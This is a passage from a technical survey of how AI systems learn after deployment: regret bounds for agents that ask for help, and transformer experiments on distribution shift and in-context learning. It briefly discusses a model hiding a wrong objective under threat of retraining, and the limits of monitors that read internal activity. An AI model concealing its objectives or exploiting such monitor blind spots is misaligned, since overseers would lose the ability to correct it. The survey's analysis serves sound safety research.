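its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. In the example above, 20 errors at 1% each give a product of 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want this total to approach zero as *T* grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

This works only if advice about one situation is useful in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call their version of this assumption local generalization. They represent inputs as points in a space with *n* dimensions and assume that using the mentor's action from a nearby input changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the inputs.

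They prove that this assumption is not enough in general. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't infer which one from other sections. With *L* = 1, a wrong choice adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and half that on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, it has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. It will make about 450,000 wrong choices, leaving it roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would certainly avoid it.

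To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn online. Their algorithm, for two possible actions, keeps a weight for each of many candidate policies and asks questions at random to update these weights. It also asks for help whenever the mentor has never recommended the proposed action for a sufficiently similar input. Learning from the answers limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. The expected regret $R_T$ and the expected number of questions $|Q_T|$ satisfy

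$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \in O\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T\right),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[|Q_T|] \in O\left(T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + \text{diam}(x)^n\right)\right).$$

Here *d* measures the complexity of the policy class, a smaller σ allows more concentrated inputs, and diam(*x*) is the greatest distance between any two inputs. If the class meets a stricter condition, the result no longer depends on σ and holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs.

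The number of input dimensions makes a large difference. Counting only the powers of *T*, over a million steps an agent with one dimension has a regret of 0.01 and asks its mentor questions on 10% of steps, compared with 0.52 and 72% for ten dimensions. These figures aren't predictions, because they leave out the other factors, but they show how slowly an agent with complicated inputs might become self-sufficient. The regret is also measured only against the mentor's performance, so a careless mentor can still lead the agent into disaster.

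*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward in a world with no resets. It illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell them apart. Some definitions of regret miss this failure because they compare policies only from the agent's current state. An agent in Hell then looks successful, because every action there is equally bad. The paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path. Under similar assumptions, both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than *T*, so their averages per step approach zero.

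A Bayesian agent can decide when to ask for help without measuring distances. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021), the agent deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action. These underestimates sum to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Its requests rapidly become rarer, and the method limits the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. But a wrong prior is still a problem, and Plaut and colleagues note that computing the posterior can be impractical in complex environments.

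### Choosing not to act

Sometimes no mentor is available, but the agent can safely do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always gives a reward of zero. Following the policy can gain at most 1 per step but can lose any amount. The paper assumes that the policy works well at one familiar input, that its expected reward changes gradually with distance from that input, and that all inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

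Their algorithm abstains whenever an input is more than about ln *T* from the familiar point. It divides the area within that distance into small cubes and follows the policy in each one until the results there show that it does harm. The expected regret is

$$O\left((L+\sigma^2)\,T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\bar{\nu}(\ln T)\right),$$

where σ² now measures the noise in the rewards, and $\bar{\nu}(r)$ is the probability that an input lies at least *r* from the familiar point. The first term comes mainly from learning within the trusted area, and the second is the reward lost by abstaining outside it.

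Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary, because an algorithm that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough. But if every input is far away, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The agent might lose about as much in a single trial as it could gain over the whole period, but if it never tries, it might forfeit all that gain.

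These results apply to unfamiliar inputs from an unchanging source, so they don't cover a world that changes during use, as when the shop cuts its return period. They also assume that the system can safely do nothing, as a refund agent can by leaving a request for a person to handle. A self-driving car on a motorway doesn't have that option, because stopping in its lane is dangerous.

### Which conclusions apply to in-context learning

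Christiano's argument and Buhl and colleagues' safety case are about weight updates that reduce a loss chosen by an overseer. An in-context learner follows its adaptation rule, and there may be no such loss after release. When a supervisor reverses a refund, the reversal enters the agent's log, but no process adjusts the agent to make reversals less common. The bound of ρ*k*√*T* therefore doesn't apply automatically.

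It could still apply if the adaptation rule itself has low regret. Park, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) by giving language models a record of past losses and asking them to choose again. The models' regret was often sublinear, but GPT-4, then an advanced model, failed in some simple cases. They then trained transformers to minimize regret directly. They proved that minimizing regret in a network with a single attention layer can produce a known algorithm with sublinear regret on any sequence of bounded losses. Such an algorithm would also work on unfamiliar histories, but the proof doesn't extend to large language models. The refund agent's log is also less helpful than the record used in these tests, because it doesn't show the loss from each decision.

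In-context learning can respond on the next step, which makes the latency *k* very small. But if nothing it learns is stored between sessions, the adapting system in the earlier example might repeat its 20 errors in every session. After 50 sessions it would have made 1,000 errors, as many as the frozen system.

Hubinger's point about catastrophes applies however a system learns. The equivalence between online learning and training does not extend to learning from context, because new entries in the context don't change the weights. They do nothing further to correct a wrong objective, and they create no threat of modification for a model that hides one. Such a model would still face the threat that its developers might retrain it or shut it down.

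Developers could put the similarity check from the work on asking for help around an in-context learner. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, the total expected damage from avoidable risk is at most

$$L\varepsilon R,$$

where ε is the largest distance that still counts as familiar and *R* bounds the expected number of wrong proposals from the underlying algorithm. The check limits the added risk from each wrong action to *L*ε, whatever algorithm proposed it, provided that local generalization holds. But for a typical language-model agent nobody has a useful bound on *R*, so many small risks could still add up.

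The check also has to compare the right inputs. If it compared only the message, the day-20 refund request would count as familiar, and the agent could approve it without asking. If it also includes the log, *n* becomes much larger, and the agent may have to ask about almost everything.

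## Small transformers: which updates they learn and how far these reach

Small transformers are convenient for studying adaptation rules because researchers can choose every training task and calculate the best possible response to any history. Most of these experiments use regression, which means predicting one number from others.

### The standard experiment

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) established the usual experimental design. Each task is a list of 20 random coefficients, *w*. An input *x* is a list of 20 random numbers, and the correct answer is $y = w^\top x$, the sum of each number multiplied by its coefficient. The transformer reads pairs of inputs and answers from one task, then predicts the answer for a new input. Each training sequence has a new task, so the transformer was trained on 32 million tasks. The researchers then fixed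 its weights and tested it on tasks it had never seen.

Twenty examples determine 20 coefficients exactly, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, makes no errors from then on. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

The network can't have done this by recalling a similar task. Garg and colleagues calculated that the best match among all 32 million training tasks would have given an error of about 0.2. A version trained on only 10,000 tasks did about as well, although its best match would have given an error of about 0.5. The network had learned a general way of fitting coefficients to examples, which some later papers describe as a form of gradient descent inside the network.

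### Choosing a known task or fitting a new one

A network trained on a limited set of tasks can respond usefully to examples either by working out which training task it is facing or by estimating the coefficients from scratch.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give the best version of each. Suppose there were *M* training tasks, $w^{(1)}$ to $w^{(M)}$, and that answers include random noise with variance σ². The best way to choose is to average the training tasks, with weights that depend on how well each one fits the examples so far:

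$$\hat{w}_{\text{choose}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\right)^2\right).$$

The best way to fit, if coefficients can take any value and follow a normal distribution, is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls its estimates towards zero when there is little evidence:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{fit}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

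Here *X* and *y* hold the inputs and answers from the context, and *I* is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task has a single coefficient, and training included only the values 1 and 3. The noise variance is 0.25, every input in the context is 1, and the noise in these examples happens to be zero.

| True coefficient | Examples | Estimate by choosing | Estimate by fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, seen in training | 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
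| 3, seen in training | 10 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 5, new | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 5, new | 10 | 3.0 | 4.9 |

A model that chooses among tasks it already knows gives the right answer after one example if the task is among them, but never does if the task is new, no matter how many examples it sees.

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of tasks to find out which method they learn. Each task had eight coefficients and up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the choosing formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards fitting, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks brought the network closer to the choosing formula below the threshold, but closer to ridge regression above it, even though the set of tasks was still limited.

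This is surprising because choosing among the training tasks gives the lowest possible training error for any finite set of tasks. Ortega and colleagues argue that training pushes a network towards Bayesian prediction with the training tasks as its prior, so we would expect the network to choose. Above the threshold, the network could learn new tasks because it fell short of that optimum. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours the more general solution, but they don't identify it.

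The number of training tasks needed roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. A network may therefore learn to fit new tasks without training on most of the possible ones.

### Training on one region of the task space

In that experiment, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues instead left a region of tasks out of training. Each of their tasks has ten coefficients and a fixed overall size, so it is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They drew training tasks only from a spherical cap, the part of the surface within an angle φ of a chosen pole. A 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it.

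Researchers trained 12 networks on tasks from caps of a sphere, ranging from 15° to 180°, and tested each network on narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole. Networks trained on caps below about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, the networks did about equally well everywhere, including on the far side of the sphere, where they had seen no tasks during training. When the answers included noise, this change happened at about 135°.

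In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° contains about 94% of all tasks, because most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator. In three dimensions it contains 75%, and the change still came at about 120°, so the share of tasks covered doesn't seem to set the threshold. The tasks outside the cap are the ones least like its centre, which makes the networks' success on them more impressive than 94% coverage suggests.

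An exact Bayesian predictor would fail on these missing tasks because its prior gives them zero probability, as in the clothing game when the agent had ruled out the true label. Its estimate is always an average of points in the cap, and no such average can equal a point on the sphere outside the cap. Goddard and colleagues compare the networks with a predictor that finds the nearest point in the cap. For a cap of 120° and a task 175° from the pole, that point is 55° from the true task. The expected squared error is then about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The trained networks did better than this benchmark because they had not become the ideal predictor for their training tasks. Nobody yet knows what prior, if any, would produce their behaviour.

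### What a specialist gains

Networks trained on narrow caps did beat least squares on tasks from their own cap when the context was short, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers.

A predictor that ignores its examples and always guesses the centre of a 15° cap gives a simple estimate of this advantage. Inside the cap, its expected squared error is at most 0.07. Least squares with three examples can determine only three of the ten directions, so its average error is 0.7. But on a task 175° from the centre, the fixed guess has an error of almost 4, about four times the error of always answering zero. A specialist therefore does much better than a generalist when the task is familiar and examples are scarce, but much worse when the task is unlike those it was trained on. With many examples the advantage disappears, and the network trained on the 15° cap did worse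 than least squares even on tasks inside it.

A test with short contexts and familiar tasks would therefore favour the system most exposed to a shift. If the refund agent's developers picked the version that learned fastest from a few ordinary cases, they might be picking the one with the strongest assumptions about what a case looks like.

Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of training tasks along with the angle. They trained 480 networks, four for each combination of 12 angles and ten task counts from 4 to 2,048, and found three outcomes:

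| Outcome | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks far outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization of the training tasks | Poor | Poor |
| Specialized learning | Good | Poor |
| General learning | Good | Good |

Networks trained on few tasks memorized them. When the tasks were many but came from a narrow cap, the networks learned to handle only similar tasks, and general learning required both many tasks and a wide cap. The number of training tasks can therefore be a misleading measure of their diversity, since even thousands of tasks may be too similar to produce general learning.

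### How to spread the training tasks

Training data usually includes some tasks often and others rarely, rather than covering one region evenly and leaving out the rest. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) study how common the rare tasks should be. They compare light-tailed distributions, such as the normal distribution, in which extreme tasks almost never occur, with heavy-tailed ones, in which they occur occasionally.

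They split a network's error into two parts. One is the difficulty of identifying the task from the context. For an ideal Bayesian predictor with *T* examples, they prove that the expected distance between its beliefs and the true task θ\* is at most

$$\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right).$$

Here π(θ\*) is the density of the training distribution at the true task, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how distance is measured. For a task six standard deviations from the average, the logarithm is about 19 under a normal distribution, but about 8 under a heavy-tailed one with the same variance (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom). This part of the bound therefore needs about two and a half times as many examples to reach the same level under the normal distribution. At one and a half standard deviations, the normal distribution does slightly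 better, with a logarithm of 2.0 against 2.8.

The other part of the error comes from training on a limited number of tasks. It shrinks as that number grows, but heavy tails make large errors of this kind more likely because a limited sample represents rare, extreme tasks poorly. So although heavy tails help a network recognize unusual tasks, they require more training tasks.

Azizian and Hasan's experiments with transformers agreed with the theory. With unlimited training tasks, light tails gave lower errors for small shifts and heavy tails for large ones. The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when there were few training tasks.

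Ma and colleagues seem to reach a more cheerful conclusion, since they prove that a transformer can be robust to shifts and learn at the best possible rate. They consider training on a mixture of smooth and rough functions, where smooth ones are easier to learn. For test functions with smoothness β and *d* inputs, the error after *n* examples is at most

$$C\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The network doesn't need information about how smooth the function is. Even a method given the test distribution in advance could not improve on this rate. *C* is the same for any size of shift, as long as the chi-squared divergence is finite. In a simulation with four levels of smoothness, errors were similar with and without a shift.

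The two results are compatible because their setups differ. Ma and colleagues fix the training distribution and let the network and its training data grow as large as the shift requires. Azizian and Hasan compare training distributions, including cases where data is scarce, and their trade-off concerns the resources that Ma and colleagues assume are available. Ma and colleagues' functions also stay within fixed limits, while Azizian and Hasan's tasks can lie arbitrarily far out in a tail, and learning slows the farther out they lie.

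Neither result guarantees success on test tasks that had zero probability in training. In Azizian and Hasan's analysis, the error on these tasks may not fall to zero even with unlimited examples. But Goddard and colleagues' networks succeeded on such tasks. The theorems describe networks close to the ideal Bayesian predictor, so this success doesn't refute them, but it shows that real networks can do better than the theorems suggest.

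### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar inputs

Covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, is often a harder case for a trained network, even though the same method of fitting still gives the right answer.

Tripling either all the coefficients or all the inputs triples the answers. In Garg and colleagues' results, the transformer's error after 40 examples was 0.03 with the larger coefficients and 0.58 with the larger inputs.

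*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) shows how this can happen in a much simpler network with one layer of linear attention. When there is a single coefficient *w* to estimate, the network in effect averages *x* times *y* over the examples. This average is close to *w* times the variance of the inputs, so the network has to divide by that variance to recover *w*. It learns this divisor in training, and the divisor is then fixed in its weights. If the inputs later become twice as large, their variance is four times as large, and the network's estimate of *w* is about four times too high. More examples make the average more precise but don't correct this error.

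Zhang and colleagues prove that this network works on new tasks but not on new input distributions. Training on varied input distributions doesn't fix this, because the network can store only one correction. In their experiments, larger transformers with nonlinear layers handled new input distributions better, especially after training on varied ones. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports that transformers handle shifted inputs better when the spread of the inputs varied between training sequences.

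Larger networks still have limits. In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) trained transformers on inputs of ten numbers, each averaging zero, then tested them on inputs with higher averages. At an average of 2, performance declined gradually. At 4, the networks no longer learned from their examples, although least squares would have worked as well as before. The networks that did best on familiar inputs did not always do best on shifted ones, so an ordinary test score would not have been a reliable way to identify the safer network.

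Goddard and colleagues suggest that these networks saw too little variety in their training inputs. When they drew the inputs, instead of the tasks, from a spherical cap, general learning appeared once the cap reached about 105°, though the change was less clear than when they drew the tasks this way.

### When the task changes midway

So far, every example in the context has come from the task the network has to solve. The refund agent's log is different because the return period changed partway through.

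Suppose a learner fits one line to its whole context. It has seen 20 examples with a coefficient of 1, and then the coefficient changes to −1. After five new examples with inputs of similar size, its estimate is (20 − 5)/25 = 0.6, which still has the wrong sign. The estimate reaches zero only after 20 new examples.

A better learner considers when the change may have happened. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, use the formula

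$$\hat{y} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, m_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the probability, given the examples so far, that the task changed after example *k*, and $m_k$ is the best prediction from the examples since then. They prove that some transformer can approximate this as closely as one likes for a single change between linear tasks, though not that training will find it.

They then trained transformers on sequences of 30 examples in which the task changed once, somewhere between the 10th and 20th example. In the test, it always changed after the 12th. A network with advance information about when the change would come stopped relying on the old task at the right point, and its error rose only to roughly the level of a predictor with no relevant examples. Networks without this information made errors almost ten times as large as that baseline at the change, then recovered over the next several examples,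 about as fast as the formula allows. They had also done slightly worse than the informed network before the change, because their predictions already allowed for the possibility that the task had changed.

Even a learner that handles change as well as possible therefore makes at least one bad prediction when a change comes without warning. Advance notice can prevent this error.

Dudley and colleagues also gave an existing forecasting model the dates of public-health policy changes in Thailand, without retraining it. For forecasts made shortly before a change, the average error fell by about 25%. The refund shop could similarly note the date of its new rule in the agent's log.

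A small transformer recovers less reliably from a change in its context when its training never included one. In *When Context Sticks* (2026), Rød, Streit and colleagues trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions but never put both in one training sequence. In the tests, the context began with up to 20 examples of one kind and continued with up to 20 of the other. The more examples of the old function the context contained, the larger the network's error on the new one. New examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the one before.

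The order of training also mattered. Networks trained on linear functions first and quadratics second recovered fastest when the context switched to quadratics. They did much worse when it switched to linear functions, apparently because they had partly forgotten them. Some of their fast recovery may therefore have come from a bias toward the functions they had learned last. Networks trained on both kinds in random order recovered least when the context switched to quadratics, even though they had trained on plenty of both.

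Comparing the two studies suggests that networks need to see changes in training to handle them well. The comparison is imperfect, because the tasks differ and neither study trained the same network both with and without changes. Dudley and colleagues' networks had also learned to handle exactly one change within a fixed range of times, so they might do worse if the task changed twice or much later.

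Gradual change calls for a different update rule, one that gives more weight to recent examples. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, study tasks whose coefficients drift a little at each step. They find that gated linear attention, which can reduce the influence of older inputs, makes smaller errors because it learns how much to favour recent ones. This is a disadvantage when the task is stable, because the network discards evidence that is still valid.

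### What the thresholds depend on

These experiments isolate the adaptation rule from most of what surrounds it in a deployed system. The researchers know every training task, and the context contains the correct answers. The network does not cause any distribution shift itself and has no reward to pursue in an unintended way. If it fails, the cause is what it learned to do with examples.

The thresholds are much less general than the patterns. They move when the researchers change details of the set-up:

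| What the researchers varied | Set-up | Where general learning began |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training tasks | 8 coefficients, standard network | 16,384 to 32,768 tasks |
| Number of training tasks | 8 coefficients, smaller network | 2,048 to 4,096 tasks |
| Number of training tasks | 32 coefficients, larger network | About 65,000 tasks |
| Angle of the cap | Linear tasks, no noise | About 120° |
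| Angle of the cap | Linear tasks with noise, or yes/no answers | About 135° |
| Angle of the cap | Nonlinear tasks, all parameters drawn together | About 60° |
| Angle of the cap | Nonlinear tasks, parameters drawn layer by layer | About 135° |

The last two rows use the same kind of function and differ only in how the researchers drew its parameters, yet the threshold more than doubles. Network depth did not change the angle for linear tasks, although a larger network could need more training tasks. There is no simple rule for scaling these numbers up.

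It isn't clear what to measure in a large language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them. There is also no agreed way to define the angle between tasks such as handling a refund and translating a letter, as there is for two linear tasks. Rød and colleagues also warn against reading their results as quantitative claims about large language models.

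Developers can still test for the patterns in their own systems. They could give the refund agent logs with 10, 100 and 1,000 cases under the old rule, followed by the same few reversals, and see whether a longer history makes it slower to stop applying the old rule.

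## Inside the model: how context changes the computation

Tests on sample logs can show how the refund agent responds to those logs, but not how it will respond to others. Knowing what the network does with its context would help predict that. Some papers present a construction, a set of weights chosen by hand that would make a transformer learn in a certain way. This proves that such a network is possible, but not that training produces one. Interventions provide stronger evidence because researchers change part of a trained model's internal activity and check whether its output changes as they predicted.

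### How attention works

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, fixed weight matrices turn each token's list into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then adds their values to the current token's list *e*:

$$e \leftarrow e + \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

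Here $v_i$ is the value of token *i*, and $a_i$ is larger the better that token's key matches the query. Training fixes the matrices, but the queries, keys and values depend on the text. When the refund agent reads "day 20" in a new request, attention can bring in information from an earlier day-20 case that a supervisor reversed, which changes the numbers that later layers work with.

Standard transformers convert the matches into shares that add up to one, a step called softmax. Linear attention leaves this step out, which makes it easier to analyse.

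### Gradient descent in one layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, construct a layer of linear attention that performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. Suppose the layer has to find the coefficient *w* in *y* = *wx* from *N* examples. The loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

Starting from *w* = 0, one step of size η gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input *x* is

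$$w_1 x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

This is a linear attention layer in which *x* is the query, each $x_i$ is a key and each $y_i$ is a value. The fixed weights hold the factor η/*N*.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.4, the factor is 0.2 and the sum is 2 + 8 = 10, so $w_1$ = 2, which is correct. For *x* = 3 the layer predicts 6. The table shows what the same layer does with other contexts.

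| Examples in the context | True coefficient | Layer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −3), (2, −6) | −3 | −3 |
| (2, 4), (4, 8) | 2 | 8 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4), each given twice | 2 | 4 |

The layer can learn a new coefficient, but its step size works only for a certain input size and number of examples. The third row shows the same failure that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found when inputs became larger.

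Training finds this solution in simple cases. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten examples each. The trained layer made the same errors as one step of gradient descent with the best step size, including on inputs larger than any in training. After rescaling, averaging its weights with the hand-built ones did not increase the loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no other weights for such a layer achieve a lower training loss on this kind of task.

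The match is looser in larger networks. With several layers, the trained networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. With softmax and other standard components, they resembled the construction less closely. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a different construction that needs several layers for one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that training may not find the weights this construction requires, and they expect their own account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

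### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a description that fits any prompt. Let *A*(*x*) be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and *A*(*C*, *x*) its output with context *C*. The next part of the network multiplies this output by a weight matrix *W*. Dherin and colleagues look for a change to *W* that would have the same effect as the context:

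$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C, x).$$

The smallest such change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\left[A(C,x) - A(x)\right]A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

If these were single numbers, with *W* = 3 and a context that raised the attention output from 2 to 4, Δ*W* would be 3, because (3 + 3) × 2 = 3 × 4. In a real network *W* is a large matrix, but Δ*W* always has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

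The derivation assumes that *A*(*x*) isn't zero and that the network multiplies the attention output by a matrix before doing anything else with it. Most transformers also add each layer's input to its output, and for these the context is equivalent to changing both *W* and a bias term. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to the design of Google's Gemma models, provided certain intermediate values aren't zero.

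The equation assumes so little that it holds even for a network with random weights or a prompt full of nonsense, so it isn't evidence that a model has learned anything useful. The network never computes Δ*W*. Dherin and colleagues show that adding tokens one at a time changes Δ*W* in steps that have the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of changes can be written that way.

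*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives some evidence that the implicit changes are useful in practice. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they reduced the error about as fast as fine-tuning on the same examples, and pointed in a similar direction to the changes made by fine-tuning. The paper leaves the same analysis of models trained on language to future work.

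### Objections from real language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that results on regression don't carry over to language models. The regression networks train on sequences of examples from one family of tasks, whereas a language model trains to predict the next word of ordinary text. The weights that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand also differ from those in real language models. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in their query and key matrices would be zero, but the real model has far fewer values near zero.

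Shen and colleagues' most direct evidence that in-context learning differs from gradient descent concerns the order of examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But LLaMA-7B gave noticeably different answers when given the same eight examples in ten different orders. Some versions of gradient descent take examples in small batches and do depend on order, but LLaMA-7B was more sensitive to order than those versions were.

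Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples they otherwise put in its prompt. The two methods led the model to favour different words, and learning from the prompt was usually more accurate. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified news stories with 42% accuracy, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may use the examples in its prompt to recognize a task it has already learned.

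These results are evidence against the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent for every language model and task. Shen and colleagues concede that this claim may be too strong to be a fair target. They also couldn't test every part of the network that might contain a smaller model being trained by gradient descent.

The objections don't refute Dherin and colleagues' equation, because it holds for any weights. But Shen and colleagues count an algorithm as equivalent to in-context learning only if it turns the examples into one set of weights that works for every query. Δ*W* is different for each query, so the equation doesn't establish the equivalence they reject.

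Sensitivity to order means the refund agent could make different decisions from the same ten reversals, depending on where they fall in the log. A test with only one arrangement wouldn't reveal this.

### Heads that copy

Each attention layer contains several heads, which compare tokens separately. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. A and B can be a pair that never occurred together in training, such as a new customer's name and order number.

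A related kind of head handles patterns in which the next token is uncertain. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports that small transformers trained on random sequences learned to count how often each token had followed the current one. If B has followed A three times and C has followed it once, such a network gives B a probability of about 75% when A appears again.

Copying lets a model use facts that are new to it, but only by repeating what the context contains. It also works as well on out-of-date entries as on current ones. If the log has 300 approvals of day-20 requests and five reversals, an attention head that counts entries would still make approval the more likely output.

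### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Examples can also determine which task a model performs. Dherin and colleagues describe two studies from 2023, by Hendel and colleagues and by Todd and colleagues, that extracted a list of numbers from a model's activity while it processed examples of a task. Adding this list to the model's activity on a new prompt, without the examples, made it perform the task. For instance, with a list taken from "hot, cold; tall, short", a model might answer "fast" with "slow".

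Ablation (switching off part of a network) can show whether a model depends on the heads that carry this information. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that these heads contribute more than induction heads to learning from a few examples. The two groups share few heads, but heads in each group tend to show some of the other group's behaviour.

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traces how Gemma-2 2B, a small language model, builds a representation of a task from the examples in its prompt. Lower layers represent each example in light of the ones before it, and higher layers combine these representations. This may be one reason the order of the examples matters.

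However, a model may spread its representation of a task across several tokens. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify the task with 100% accuracy from the activity at a single token in Llama-3.2-3B. Yet replacing that activity with activity from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the activity at the answers of all the examples at once, about 30% of the way through the network, made the model switch in 96% of cases. This worked only if the two tasks had answers in a similar format. The pattern held in four models, all with about three billion parameters or fewer.

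The gap between 100% and zero shows a risk in monitoring a model by reading its internal activity. The monitor might correctly identify the task from a place where changing the activity has no effect on the output.

These experiments transfer representations of tasks that the model can already do. A task representation can select the skill of applying a return deadline, and a copying head can supply the number 14. If a new situation requires a skill the model didn't learn in training, moving a representation from another prompt won't create it.

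### Giving familiar words new relations

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether context can change how a model represents words. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words from a random walk between neighbours on the grid. As the sequence grew longer, the model's representations of the words came to form a grid. Soon afterwards, its predictions of the next word became much more accurate.

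When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled circle, the normal order still dominated the model's representations. The scrambled order appeared in weaker components, but with enough context the model predicted the scrambled neighbours well.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so a model that copies earlier pairs will make valid predictions without any map of the grid. Switching off the copying heads made the model substantially worse at the task.

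Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B uses both methods. They gave it one walk on a grid and another on a ring, both ending in the same word. When they copied the model's internal state at the last word from the grid run into the ring run, its predictions shifted almost completely to that word's neighbours on the grid. This happened even for pairs that never appeared in the ring walk. Adding an average "grid minus ring" direction produced about 45% of the full shift, while random directions had almost no effect.

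The first intervention doesn't rule out copying. The grid walk may have contained the missing pairs, so the state the researchers moved could already have held copied answers. The average direction is better evidence for a general representation of the grid, but it had much less effect on pairs missing from the ring walk. By one measure, the representations also fit the ring slightly less well with more context, going from 0.785 to 0.828 (lower is better).

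A model may make little use of even a good internal map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave similar walks to four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models predicted valid next words when they continued the walk directly. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although their representations matched the grid just as well.

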